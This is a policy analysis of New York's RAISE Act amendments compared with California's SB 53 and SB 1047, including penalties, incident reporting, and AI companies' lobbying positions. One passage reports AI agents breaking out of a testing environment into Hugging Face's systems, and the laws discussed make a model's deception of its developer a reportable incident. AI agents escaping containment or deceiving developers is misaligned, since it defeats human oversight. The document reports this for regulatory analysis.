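The table compares the *Responsible AI safety and education act* as passed (New York State Senate, 2025) with the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) and with SB 53.

| Subject | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs; also models distilled from one at a cost above $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same as amended RAISE |
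| Large developer | Has spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Same as amended RAISE |
| Safety framework | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm; cybersecurity; detailed test procedures; senior staff responsible for compliance | A detailed account of how the developer handles ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use | The same ten subjects |
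| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Incidents reportable before any harm | Theft of weights, autonomous behavior, failure of controls and unauthorized use, if they show an increased risk of critical harm | Only a model's deception of its developer, if it materially increases catastrophic risk | Same as amended RAISE |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | 15 days; 24 hours for the same emergencies |
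| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Where reports go | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

The Public Press estimates that the provisions New York took from California match SB 53 by about 95%. This estimate covers only the borrowed provisions. Of the amending bill's 455 lines, 59 (13%) deal with registration, fees and general rulemaking, which SB 53 doesn't include, so no more than about 87% of the whole text can match. New York also didn't copy SB 53's whistleblower protections, public computing project or ban on local rules.

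The 95% figure is believable if it refers only to the provisions New York borrowed from California. The two laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents the same way and have the same exemption for good-faith statements. New York also kept California's list of the benefits of AI, so its law mentions "wildfire forecasting and prevention" as a benefit for New Yorkers.

The two laws describe the safety framework slightly differently. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A vague framework would therefore be easier to challenge in New York.

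The larger change was replacing the original act's safety protocol with the kind of framework California requires. The protocol had to describe protections that, if they worked, would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, so the attorney general could have argued that Google's were too weak. Under the amended law, Google chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, explains them and then has to follow them. The state can fine Google for publishing an incomplete framework or not following it, but would struggle to fine it for choosing weak safeguards.

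The amendments also removed two ways for outsiders to check a developer's work. Under the original act, developers had to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. State officials could also ask to see the protocol without the usual redactions for trade secrets.

In other respects, the amended law requires more reporting from Google than the original act did. It adds a public report with each new frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessment, and a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months (or on another agreed schedule). California already requires both from Google, so they shouldn't add much work.

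### If someone steals a model

Suppose intruders copy the weights of an unreleased Gemini model in March 2027, and nobody has yet come to harm.

Under the original act, Google would almost certainly have had to report the theft. Within 72 hours, it would have had to give the attorney general and the homeland security division the date of the theft, the reasons it qualified as a safety incident and a brief description. A theft counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so the Public Press slightly overstates the duty when it describes it as unconditional. A theft by people capable of breaking into Google would have met that test, though an employee opening the wrong file might not have.

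Under the amended act, as under SB 53, Google wouldn't have to report the theft. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger wouldn't change this, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If Google had failed to protect the weights as it promised in its framework, it would have broken the law, but the state would have to find out about the theft before it could act.

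Suppose the thieves use the model in September to attack a hospital's computers, and patients are injured. Google would have to tell New York within 72 hours of having good reason to believe this had happened, and California within 15 days. By then the authorities would have lost six months in which they could have looked for the thieves or warned likely targets. If the attack caused $800 million in damage but no injuries, Google would probably never have to report it, because property damage alone has to be reported only above $1 billion.

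In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Neither version of the RAISE Act applied at the time. The original would probably have required a report, since its list of incidents included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". Under the amended version, the reporting requirement would depend on whether the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls.

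### What a first violation could cost

The second example is a model that cost just over $100 million to train, the threshold for coverage under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. The table also shows how long Alphabet would take to bring in each maximum fine, based on its reported 2025 revenue of about $403 billion, or roughly $767,000 a minute.

| Text | Highest penalty for a first violation | Time for Alphabet to take in that much revenue |
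|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | About $10 million (10% of the model's cost) | 13 minutes |
| RAISE as passed | $10 million | 13 minutes |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 78 seconds |
| RAISE as amended | $1 million | 78 seconds |

New York's amendments cut the fines by 90%, a change critics often mention, but neither the old nor the new amount would worry a company of Google's size. Several violations at once would cost more, and the damage to Google's reputation could be much greater than the fine.

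SB 1047's penalty would have risen with the cost of training the model, so a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have brought a $100 million penalty. The other three texts set fixed maximum penalties, which matter less as companies spend more on training.

Google probably gained more from another change to the penalties. The original act let the attorney general ask a court for an order as well as a fine. The amended article provides only for fines, although it doesn't change the attorney general's powers under other laws. An order blocking Google from offering a new Gemini model in New York could have cost it far more than $10 million.

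### Which changes mattered to Google

The change from a spending test to a revenue test made no difference to Google, which is well above both thresholds, but it helped companies that spend heavily on training before they earn much. These companies must still publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. If anything, this puts Google at a slight disadvantage against well-funded startups.

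The loss of the release ban gave Google more freedom to release risky models. If its tests showed that a new Gemini model would seriously help hackers, and its safeguards only partly solved the problem, the original act would have required Google to decide whether the remaining risk was "unreasonable", knowing that the attorney general might disagree and sue. The amended act lets Google release the model as long as it publishes a summary of its assessment and follows its own framework.

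Lapowsky wrote that Hochul's draft wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its safety tests. The final law doesn't either, but if Google promises in its framework not to release such a model, releasing one would break the law. Google can change that promise, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The original ban also covered internal use, because the act defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as development and testing. Google could have broken the law by using a dangerous model internally. The amended act defines "deploy" as making a model available to others. For internal use, Google only has to describe and follow its own procedures and send the state confidential summaries.

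Lapowsky's source saw the removal of distillation as a benefit to China, but it may have helped Google too. Google has used distillation to make smaller Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. Under the original act, such a model could have counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. Under the amended act, it counts only if its own computing exceeds 10^26 operations.

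CCIA had complained that the bill would void contract terms shifting liability to a model's users, an issue that could have mattered to Google. The text that passed in June 2025 has no clause voiding such terms, so no amendment was needed.

Google's new duties are mostly small. It must file a disclosure statement at least every two years and can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid fees. A private company has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. Because Google's ultimate parent is publicly traded, Google has to list only those who own at least half of it.

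The new office's power to write rules could matter more. It may consider further reporting requirements if it thinks they would help safety and transparency, so New York's requirements could diverge from California's without a new law. The office might try to restore the requirement to report stolen weights. Google could then argue that an agency can't restore by regulation what the legislature deliberately removed, and it might win.

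### The arguments over copying California

The practical case for copying SB 53 is that Google can run one compliance system for both states. It can write a single framework, publish the same report on each new model, and teach its staff one definition of a critical safety incident. It can meet both deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued on these grounds that the RAISE Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules" and doesn't add to a patchwork of state laws.

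The public also benefits, because reports in the same form are easier to compare and New York can enforce the rules if California doesn't. New York would also keep its law if California repealed SB 53.

But this argument doesn't justify every change. Common definitions save work when two states want the same document, but a duty to report stolen weights to New York alone would have added very little work. Google would have had to send one short notice in a rare emergency, when it would already have been investigating the theft.

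The argument is stronger against the release ban. A company would find it awkward to release a flagship model in every state but New York, so New York's judgment of what counts as an unreasonable risk could have determined which models the whole country got. That is a lot of power for one state's attorney general, though people who think these models are dangerous may welcome it.

The critics care most about early warning. Gounardes knew that California's law didn't cover theft without injury, and he had deliberately written the original RAISE Act differently. "We intended to close a loophole," Richling told the Public Press. One of Lapowsky's sources complained more broadly that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become "the ceiling".

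The critics have the better argument about theft, because a stolen frontier model is a clear event that the state could act on. The original list of incidents did have a weakness, since it included "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", and a cautious company might have reported many minor faults to the state. But the act required evidence of increased risk, which would have excluded many of those reports, and legislators could have narrowed the list further while keeping theft on it.

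The two states' agreement also hasn't produced the national standard that Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, had hoped for. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements but adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Google will presumably need an outside audit for Illinois even though California dropped its audit requirement.

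### Did Google ask for the changes?

The reporting on the December negotiations doesn't connect Google to any particular change. The Public Press says the aligned laws pleased developers, including Google. That is a fair guess, since the changes suited Google, but the article quotes nobody from the company.

Some evidence also suggests that associations funded by Google did not dictate the draft. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul had gone further than Tech:NYC wanted. During the earlier talks, the group had indicated that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment, so this account comes only from people who opposed the draft. It is more credible because they had little reason to make Tech:NYC look moderate.

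One source's "gut reaction" was that Hochul had been scared by Leading the Future, the super PAC that had just begun advertising against Bores. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that donations "have no impact on government decisions". Both statements are weak evidence. Even if the source was right, Google is not a known donor to the super PAC.

Google may still have made its case privately, but this is an inference from Alphabet's lobbying spending and what Google stood to gain.

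### Registration and the new office

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In September 2026 Hochul announced that Marc Gilman, its first full-time employee, would be deputy director for the RAISE Act. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local radio station's report on the announcement, registration would begin in November.

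Members of the public will also be able to report suspected incidents to DIGIT. A Google employee could use this route, but New York didn't copy SB 53's special whistleblower protections.

The state has since opened its registration portal, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of such developers, and Google meets the same revenue test. A state spokesperson wouldn't explain how New York would act against a company that didn't register.

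Hochul also launched a research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to test advanced models independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The center could make up for part of what the amendments removed, depending on how much access companies give it, but the amended act doesn't require Google to hand over a model for testing.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Department of Financial Services has set quarterly deadlines for summaries of internal risks, and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Google will therefore deal with one agency that collects its reports and another that can sue it.

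### RAISE Act 2.0

Hochul's position has changed since she insisted on California's text. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that she said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". SB 1047 had a similar shutdown requirement.

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stricter bill, S. 10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop, it would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. The change is meant to include well-funded companies that haven't yet released a product. Google should easily meet the spending threshold.

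The bill would bring back much of what the chapter amendments took out. Companies would have to report a significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours, and the attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model in New York. State-licensed examiners would check companies' safety practices and risk assessments.

It would also go beyond the original act. Companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated. DIGIT could limit the computing power they use for training and automated research if this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. This provision probably has the most serious consequences for Google, because a limit on computing power could slow its next model in a way that no fine in the earlier bills could.

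PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports new penalties of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, about two hours of Alphabet's revenue. The bill would also require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, which may get more attention inside Google than the fine.

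Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that every major frontier company had seen its models do things they "really weren't supposed to". He argued that outside examiners need enough technical skill to challenge what companies tell them. He pointed to the Hugging Face investigation, in which outside researchers had only a few days and limited access to company information. This is a good argument for giving examiners legal powers, but it doesn't settle whether a state office should also be able to ration computing.

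Google's position on the RAISE Act 2.0 is unclear. The associations it funds objected to outside audits in 2025 and would probably do so again. They may have plenty of time to lobby, because if the bill hasn't passed when New York's legislative session ends at the close of 2026, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

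## How did Google's positions compare with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta?

Google opposed SB 1047 in its own name and has no known public position on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anthropic negotiated over SB 1047, came to mildly favor it, and later endorsed SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because it wanted federal rules, but came to support state laws once they began to match each other. Meta opposed SB 1047 largely because of how it would affect open models, and later put tens of millions of dollars into elections.

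### Anthropic

Anthropic took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047 in a letter of 23 July 2024 from Hank Dempsey, its state policy lead, to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024). It did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes Anthropic requested, but made no promise if they made only some. The committee amended the bill about three weeks later.

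Dempsey accepted what he called the bill's "safety core", which was that a frontier developer should have a written safety plan, tell the public honestly how it works, and have an incentive to make it effective. He mainly objected to the state enforcing standards for these plans before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's plan, and using it for a product launch had still "uncovered many ambiguities". He thought a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong things.

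He proposed that companies spending more than $100 million to train a model should publish a plan but decide its contents themselves. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company had no plan, didn't carry it out or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. A company with a bad plan could share the liability even if someone else had misused its model.

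Dempsey defended this last part by comparing AI models to laptops. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, a court wouldn't blame the manufacturer, because it couldn't have prevented the attack. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Dempsey argued that it has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. The trade associations that Google funds were arguing nearly the opposite.

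The plan's weakness is that it relies on companies fearing a lawsuit after a disaster. Dempsey wrote that skeptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", but a disaster would mostly harm other people. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Wiener liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. It also cites a Vox report that the letter disappointed safety groups, which had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight.

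Anthropic also asked for many smaller changes. The table follows some of its requests through the August amendments and into SB 53.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Division removed; another agency received some of its powers | No such division |
| Companies choose the content of their safety plans | Partly; the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm | Yes |
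| The plan counts when a court assesses liability for a catastrophe | Yes | No new liability |
| 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection for employees but not contractors | No | Yes |
| No checks on cloud customers | No | Yes |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said his August amendments to SB 1047 took Anthropic's concerns into account. Nobody has said the same about SB 53 or explained why legislators removed contractors from that bill in September 2025. Anthropic had asked for the same exclusion a year earlier, arguing that "contractor" could cover anyone from data labelers to food vendors. That request is a plausible source of the change, but Anthropic's letter was about SB 1047 and doesn't prove what the company asked for on SB 53.

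Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August 2024 that the amended bill was "halfway between" Anthropic's own version and the original (Anthropic, 2024). He said that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". He never asked Newsom to sign the bill, although people often describe the letter as support.

Amodei thought the amended bill would impose a "feasible compliance burden" on companies like Anthropic, and that the risk to innovation was now much smaller. His view doesn't directly contradict Google's, because Google had complained about the stricter June text, which Anthropic hadn't supported either. Amodei still worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to judge something as vague as "reasonable care".

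Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the amendments that weakened it. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said the bill would legally require what it and other frontier developers already did, so that no company could gain by quietly cutting back on safety. It also wanted developers to be required to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, and it warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It didn't ask for the return of outside audits, which had just been removed from the bill.

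Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though the bill lacked something important by the company's earlier standard. In 2024, Amodei told Newsom that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He listed "harder incentives", such as liability for catastrophes, among the essential elements of a good law. SB 53 has only modest fines and creates no new liability. Anthropic may reasonably have decided that a modest law was better than another veto, but it didn't mention the change in its position when it endorsed the bill.

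Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which reviewed the company's state filings. That is much less than the total Google reported for all its California lobbying in 2025, which was at least $3.5 million. Anthropic may have used part of the $200,000 to lobby legislators to soften the bill before the company endorsed it.

Anthropic was slower to support the RAISE Act. In June 2025 Jack Clark, one of its founders, publicly expressed concern about the effect on smaller companies. Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and Anthropic expressed support. Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs, said the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them", according to an encyclopedia article on the RAISE Act.

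### OpenAI

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter dated the same day as Amodei's letter to Newsom. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, addressed it to Wiener and copied Newsom and the Assembly. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that this was a job for the federal government.

Kwon said that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have the experts. If states hired from the same small pool, he argued, each agency would have fewer experts. He said different state laws would slow companies down and weaken the country's lead over China, and predicted that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California. He left states a role in other subjects, such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centers and power plants.

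His point about expertise is a good one, because a state attorney general's office is unlikely to have specialists in biological weapons. But the federal system he described consisted mostly of voluntary commitments, bills that hadn't passed, and an executive order by President Biden. The Markup noted that the Republican Party had promised to repeal that order. Amodei's letter contains a fair answer. He agreed that such risks "might be best handled at the federal level" but doubted that Congress would act in time, and he suggested that California could use guidance from federal experts in its own rules.

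Senator Scott Wiener replied on the day he received OpenAI's letter. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is almost exactly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and a planned Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state being in charge of them, not to what they would require.

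Wiener overstated OpenAI's position when he added that the company "appears to acknowledge" that the bill's core duties were reasonable and practical. Kwon had supported only "the intent behind some of its provisions", and a company can dislike a requirement without disputing it in a letter. Wiener was more convincing when he argued that Californians would have no data privacy law if the state had always waited for Congress to act.

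OpenAI tried a different approach on 11 August 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a frontier developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), doesn't mention SB 53, which was the main bill on the subject before the legislature. Lehane warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California environmental law that critics blame for making housing hard to build. In a public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) complained that about 1,000 state bills could create a patchwork of rules.

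This would have spared companies some duplicate work but defeated much of SB 53's purpose. Transformer explained that the European code requires developers to write safety frameworks and model reports but not to publish them in full. The publication requirement was SB 53's main addition. A federal testing agreement might not have led to any public document. Most frontier developers other than Meta had already signed the European code, so the proposal would probably have excused Google as well as OpenAI.

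Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, didn't believe that OpenAI cared much about harmonizing rules. He noted that it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation and suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". OpenAI's later behavior partly fits his view.

IAPP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it in December. Both also called for federal legislation, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. OpenAI's support is evidence only of its view of the compromise, because it hadn't responded to a reporter's questions about the much stricter bill that passed in June.

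OpenAI wanted a single set of rules in both 2024 and 2026, but it moved from using that goal to oppose a state law, in Kwon's letter, to using it to encourage states to copy one another. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called the new position "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass matching laws until the country has a national standard in practice. He approved of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

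Lehane also warned states against "policy creep" and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. The state examiners in the RAISE Act 2.0 seem to conflict with that advice, although he wrote before its sponsors introduced it. But he listed independent audits among the essential parts of a good law, which goes beyond what California or New York requires. This suggests that his company was not just seeking fewer rules.

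Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money to the super PAC Leading the Future, so his donation should be treated separately from the company's positions. The San Francisco Public Press does not name OpenAI itself among the donors. Lapowsky reported that in December 2025 the super PAC ran an advertisement claiming that the RAISE Act would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules". OpenAI expressed support for the act later that month, but Hochul had won the rewrite in between, so the two positions don't necessarily conflict. There is no public evidence that OpenAI and Brockman coordinated them.

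### Meta

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent a five-page letter opposing SB 1047 to Wiener, Newsom's staff and key legislators on 25 June 2024. Korte and Gardiner described it as the first time Meta had spoken out about AI regulation at the state level. Like Google, Meta had until then mostly left the subject to trade groups.

Sherman's argument followed from Meta's reliance on its open Llama models. He wrote that the bill would make developers responsible for uses they couldn't prevent, so they would stop releasing open models, and startups that relied on those models would have to choose among a few closed ones. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he also complained that companies would have to meet safety tests for which "there are no existing benchmarks."

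Wiener answered that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". Both statements were true, but neither addressed Sherman's concern that a developer might stop publishing its models even if the law let it continue. The concern was reasonable under the June text, which left the original developer responsible for most modified versions of its models. Meta couldn't have supervised all the models based on Llama 3, since outsiders had uploaded more than 600 of them to Hugging Face soon after its release, according to the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*.

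Sherman's complaint about benchmarks was weaker because Meta had promised in Seoul to run such tests. Anthropic agreed that the science was young but concluded that companies should publish their methods and improve them. Lawmakers could still impose a legal duty without established standards, but they needed to write it carefully.

Meta praised SB 53 after Newsom signed it, but its position while the bill was before the legislature is unclear. SB 53 creates no liability for modified models, so Sherman's main objection no longer applied, which may be why Meta found the law acceptable.

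Meta has made no known public statement about the RAISE Act. Apart from its lobbying spending in New York, the evidence on its position comes from the AI Alliance, which Meta helped to start. The Alliance asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 and later advertised against the RAISE Act. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated that the New York campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Universities also belong to the Alliance, so its advertisements are no better evidence of Meta's view than a Chamber of Progress letter is of Google's.

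Meta's largest known payments were for elections. It put $65 million into two super PACs that mostly support tech-friendly candidates in California and oppose AI bills that Meta considers burdensome, according to a Politico report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. One of them, Meta California, launched in August 2025 while SB 53 was pending. The $65 million is more than 300 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying over SB 53, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Meta was trying to influence who would vote on future bills. None of the $65 million can be assigned to SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

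### The four companies and the three bills

The table gives each company's own position first. "No statement found" means only that, since a company may have spoken to legislators privately.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | Opposed; own letter, June 2024 | **No statement found**; six associations it funds opposed the bill or sought changes, July–September 2025 | **No statement found**; five associations it funds criticized or opposed the bill, May–June 2025 |
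| **Anthropic** | "Support if amended"; own letter, 23 July 2024. Benefits "likely outweigh" costs; own letter, 21 August 2024 | Endorsed; own statement, 8 September 2025 | Worried about smaller companies; executive's comment, June 2025. Supported the agreed compromise; statement to the press, December 2025 |
| **OpenAI** | Opposed; own letter, 21 August 2024 | Asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments instead; own letter, 11 August 2025 | **No statement found** before the signing. Supported the agreed compromise; statement to the press, December 2025 |
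| **Meta** | Opposed; own letter, 25 June 2024 | Position before the signing unclear. Praised the law afterward; own statement, 2025 | **No statement found**; AI Alliance advertised against the bill, late 2025 |

The four companies would have looked much more alike if the table had used only their associations' positions. Lovely notes that all four belonged to TechNet in 2024, and TechNet opposed SB 1047. Anthropic was therefore helping to fund opposition to the bill while negotiating with its author and telling the governor that the bill was probably worth having.

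### Where their reasons conflicted

Anthropic and Meta disagreed most directly about responsibility for misuse. Meta's Sherman thought it unfair to hold a developer liable for what strangers did with its model. Anthropic's Dempsey thought a developer should share the blame for a catastrophe if its own poor safety plan had contributed to it. They differed partly because Anthropic can watch for abuse of its models and cut off a customer, which Meta can't do with Llama. Google can do the same with its main Gemini models, but it isn't clear from its known statements which side it took, though the associations it funds sided with Meta.

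OpenAI and Anthropic both preferred federal rules but disagreed about what to do without them. OpenAI's Kwon treated that preference as a reason to reject SB 1047, while Anthropic wrote in its SB 53 endorsement that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The reported parts of Google's letter on SB 1047 don't mention federal authority. Google reportedly lobbied in 2025 for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which suggests that its position was closer to OpenAI's, but the press accounts of that lobbying don't give Google's reasons.

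Google, OpenAI and Meta all argued that SB 1047 would damage California's position in AI. OpenAI's Kwon warned that engineers would leave the state, and Meta's Sherman said the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Anthropic, like OpenAI, is based in San Francisco and would have faced the same rules, but Amodei found the amended bill manageable. Anthropic had already applied its own safety policy to two product launches and called the burden reasonable.

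Google's other reported argument, that the bill would do little about *known* risks, doesn't appear in the letters from Anthropic or OpenAI or in the press accounts of Meta's. Amodei argued the reverse, writing that catastrophic risks were the most serious and the least likely to be dealt with by the market, and that serious misuse could be possible within one to three years. On this point, at least, Google and Anthropic disagreed about the purpose of an AI law.

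### Why the companies differed

No company has fully explained its choices, so most of what follows is conjecture. Some explanations fit the record much better than others.

Business model explains Meta's position well, since Meta cited its dependence on open models as a reason in its letter. It does little to explain the positions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all sold access to closed models in 2024 but disagreed on SB 1047.

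Anthropic's position may have a subtler commercial explanation. It had already paid for a detailed safety policy and promoted itself as a careful company, so a law that made its competitors do similar work would cost it little. Anthropic comes close to saying this in its SB 53 endorsement, where it welcomes "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory". But it is conjecture that this advantage decided its position. Google also had a safety framework by May 2024 and would have had some of the same advantage, but it opposed SB 1047.

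Company size does little to explain the four companies' positions on the bill. Anthropic, the smallest of the four in 2024, was the least hostile, even though rules with fixed costs are harder on smaller companies. OpenAI was also far smaller than Google and Meta, but it opposed the bill as they did. Size does help explain the spending, since few companies could easily put $65 million into state politics.

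Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon by August 2024, according to Lovely, who suggests that such investments can affect a company's priorities. But Anthropic did not oppose SB 1047 or keep quiet about SB 53, as it would have done if Google's stake had determined its policy.

A few of Anthropic's requests did suit Google. It asked legislators to remove the checks on cloud customers and the rule that cloud providers and AI developers publish uniform prices, both of which would have applied to Google. But Dempsey's stated reason, that neither provision did much to prevent catastrophes, is plausible. The idea that Anthropic made these requests for Google's benefit is conjecture without direct evidence.

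Ties to other investors also do little to explain the companies' positions. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that Microsoft was officially neutral on SB 1047, while OpenAI, in which it had invested heavily, opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz is a better example of possible investor influence. The firm campaigned hard against the bill and had invested in OpenAI, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. But Meta and OpenAI each had their own reasons for their positions, so investor influence isn't needed to explain them.

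Anthropic may have taken a different position because its leaders worried more about catastrophes or trusted Congress less. Its letters support this explanation, since it offered to accept a share of liability that the rest of the industry was trying to avoid. But leaders' stated beliefs don't reliably predict their companies' positions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly called for reducing the risk of extinction, yet their companies opposed SB 1047. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, once told Vox that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours", so there is no reason to assume that Anthropic acted purely on principle.

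SB 1047 would have let courts and state officials judge a company's safety work, whereas the two later laws mostly require disclosure. As the bills became weaker, Anthropic moved from conditional support to an endorsement, OpenAI from opposition to support, and Meta from a hostile letter to praise. The changes in the bills are the best-supported explanation for these shifts, though they don't explain why the companies started with different positions. Google may have shifted in the same way, but this is a guess because it made no known statement after SB 1047.

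### Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813

The companies' differences were easier to see in 2026, when states returned to the outside audits that California had dropped. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to pay for an independent audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and Anthropic told WIRED for *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that it had been the first AI lab to do so. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and CCIA opposed it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, and NetChoice (2026) asked legislators to at least remove the audits. Google helps fund all three groups but took no known position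 itself. Neither Google nor Meta immediately replied when NBC News asked about the bill, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In California, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both, while BSA opposed them because it feared a separate Californian system of standards. Google, Anthropic and Meta have made no known statements on SB 813.
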